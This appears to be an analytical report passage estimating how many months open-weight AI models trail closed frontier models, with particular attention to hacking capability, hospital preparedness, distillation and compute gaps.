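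Dborin didn't believe the result. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures, the average gap was flat at just under five months. The main exception was coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most other measures the gap had grown moderately. The trend in the overall index mostly reflected coding, so it was a poor basis for predicting anything else.

On 3 December, Raschka measured the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days behind. That lag is about three months longer than the straight line predicted and two months shorter than the flat average predicted. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on his index, and Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader, scored 368.

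The comparison isn't exact, because Raschka used a different index, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind on the Intelligence Index as well. Neither index is a chat leaderboard. The Intelligence Index included one set of tasks graded by an AI judge until October, but coding accounted for most of the trend. Extrapolating a single index can therefore fail even when AI judges have little effect on it.

Raschka's own figures show how fragile such lines are. These are the lags of four leading open models on the day their weights came out:

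| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |

A straight line through the last three data points reaches zero in early 2029. Adding one more, Llama 3.1 405B, pushes that date eight years later, to 2037, and the data don't show which starting point is right.

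Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026) that averages can hide a single test with a very different result. Without extrapolating a trend, he predicted that open models would most likely stay 6 to 9 months behind. Raschka's 93 days is well below that range, but the 6 to 7 months that Barry found for hacking in October is within it.

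### Three lags for one ability

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Suppose that a group of hospitals wanted to know how long it had before an open model could do the same, and that it needed one month to agree on a plan and six months to carry it out. The answer depends heavily on which published lag it used:

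| Assumed lag | Where the figure comes from | Arrival in an open model | When the hospitals finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 | July 2026 | 4 months too late |
| 8 months | CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro | December 2026 | 1 month early |
| 12 months | Middle of Lambert's range in April 2026 | April 2027 | 5 months early |

With a lag of three months, the hospitals would have to do the most urgent work first and accept that the rest would come too late, while a lag of twelve would let them replace old equipment on a normal schedule. If they planned for twelve months and the lag turned out to be three, they would be exposed for four months or longer. If they planned for three and it turned out to be twelve, they would spend extra money and rush some of the work, so it makes sense to plan for the short end of the range.

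Whether the three-month forecast was right depends on what counts as "the same". In *How good is Mythos?*, a model completes the attack if it finishes all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. By that standard the forecast was right, because Kimi K3 did so once in July. The testers, quoted by TechInformed, said this meant Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it access. But on average it still got much less far through the attack than the leading American models.

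Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came next. If Z.AI kept to its schedule, it released the weights around the end of August, almost five months after Mythos Preview. On Epoch's cyber index in October, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview, so by that measure open models hadn't caught up after six months. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, therefore overstated the case in judging that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level "by all measures".

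The measured delay also depends on the starting date. In April, Lambert's Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* put the usual delay at 6 to 18 months from when a closed laboratory has an ability. Cloutier and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that Mythos finished training in mid-February. On that assumption, GLM-5.3 took about six and a half months, which is within Lambert's range, but it arrived sooner than he expected if the count starts in April.

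All these lags come from past models, and the frontier doesn't always advance at the same pace. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking but warned that this lag didn't predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps of April 2026.

A developer can also choose to delay the release of weights. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 about two weeks before it planned to publish the model's weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, called Z.AI the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Two weeks is short compared with the differences in the table, but a two-month delay would have given the hospitals a real advantage.

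A forecast can get the arrival date right without predicting when harm begins. GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox could steal files from anyone who opened a certain web page, but the attacker would still have to get people to visit it. Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends in hacking without causing a disaster. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, he largely kept his view but admitted to being nervous about it.

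Defenders can use open models too, but people disagree about how much this helps. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that such systems can fend off millions of attacks. A critic, Papadatos, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. This is a good reason to measure hospitals' preparation time as carefully as the lag before capabilities reach open-weight models.

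### From a data centre to a gaming card

The dates above are for an open model of any size. In April, Lambert guessed in Interconnects that a model like Mythos Preview might have 8 trillion parameters. Running one would take on the order of 100 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. He offers these numbers only to show his reasoning, but a model of anything near that size is much easier to download than to run.

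The cost should fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance drops about five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a cost of $10,000 a day would fall to $1,000–$2,000 after one year and $100–$400 after two. Most individuals would not rent the whole server, because hosting companies charge by the amount of text and could offer the model almost as soon as it came out.

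A model that runs at home is beyond any host's control, but it has to be far smaller. A gaming card holds at most about 40 billion parameters, a two-hundredth of Lambert's guess for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives figures for how much survives when developers distil a large model into smaller ones. The large model here is DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token but has many more in total:

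| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics but lost more than half of it on the harder competition problems and the science questions. Someone who looked only at the easier test would think R1's ability had reached a model small enough to run on a phone. Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

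Small models can gain abilities through better training methods as well as distillation. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that capabilities take 6 to 12 months to reach consumer hardware, which would put an April 2026 ability on gaming cards between October 2026 and April 2027. But that estimate comes from exam-style tests and chat votes, and nobody has measured the lag for long network attacks. A model that fits on a gaming card would have to be much smaller, so this ability seems likely to arrive after April 2027.

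### Will the lag shrink or grow?

The formula from Pilz and colleagues' model can show what would have to change. It needs one more term, for the compute that followers save by distilling stronger models and copying methods:

lag in years = log(compute gap ÷ saving from copying) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

With a tenfold compute gap, a fivefold saving and a sixfold yearly gain, the lag is a little under five months, close to what Epoch AI measured in 2026. The other rows change one number at a time:

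| Scenario | Compute gap | Saving from copying | Yearly gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly as in 2026 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 months |
| Leaders double their advantage in compute | 20 | 5 | 6 | 9 months |
| Followers can copy less | 10 | 2 | 6 | 11 months |
| Research speeds up for everyone | 10 | 5 | 10 | 4 months |

These inputs are rough, but they show that the lag depends strongly on how much followers can copy. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold. Distillation also takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, while the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Followers can copy ideas too, as when a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Ho still doubts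 that distillation and borrowed ideas together make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. Models now learn many skills by trial and error, and copying a teacher model's answers can't replace that. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicts that new rules against distillation wouldn't decide the balance between open and closed models.

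Others expect the lag to keep shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open models took to match the first important closed model of each period halved from one period to the next, most recently to 4.8 months. Another halving would give 2.4 months, but that forecast extrapolates from three data points, so it is no more reliable than Dborin's.

New entrants could also shorten the lag. After DeepSeek published R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, and Google and Nvidia now release open models of their own. More developers make it more likely that at least one publishes a strong model early. But only the strongest release counts towards the lag, so Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026 and 175 days behind, didn't change it.

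Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta, once the main supporter of open weights, was preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow "eventually". If the leading Chinese laboratories kept their flagship models closed, open models would fall further behind even if those laboratories kept pace with American ones. Funding trouble could also widen the gap. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into it as early as late 2026, and the effects to show in their models three to nine months later.

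The leaders also have an advantage in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Unless open developers' budgets grow as fast, the lag will move towards the nine months in the second row of the table.

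AI that speeds up research could shorten or lengthen the lag. If better training methods spread to everyone, followers catch up sooner, as in the last row. If the leaders use their best models to find methods and keep them secret, the lag grows, as it would with a larger compute gap. The second outcome seems more likely, because the companies with the best models and the most chips would benefit first and have little reason to publish what they find. Ho thought in April that the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

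Leading companies may also keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers. Followers would then have less to distil (the third row of the table), but the published lag could still shrink because it is measured from the public release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an open model matches it in September. The published lag is two months, although the open developer was eight months behind. Unless the company had warned them earlier, hospitals would have only those two months to prepare.
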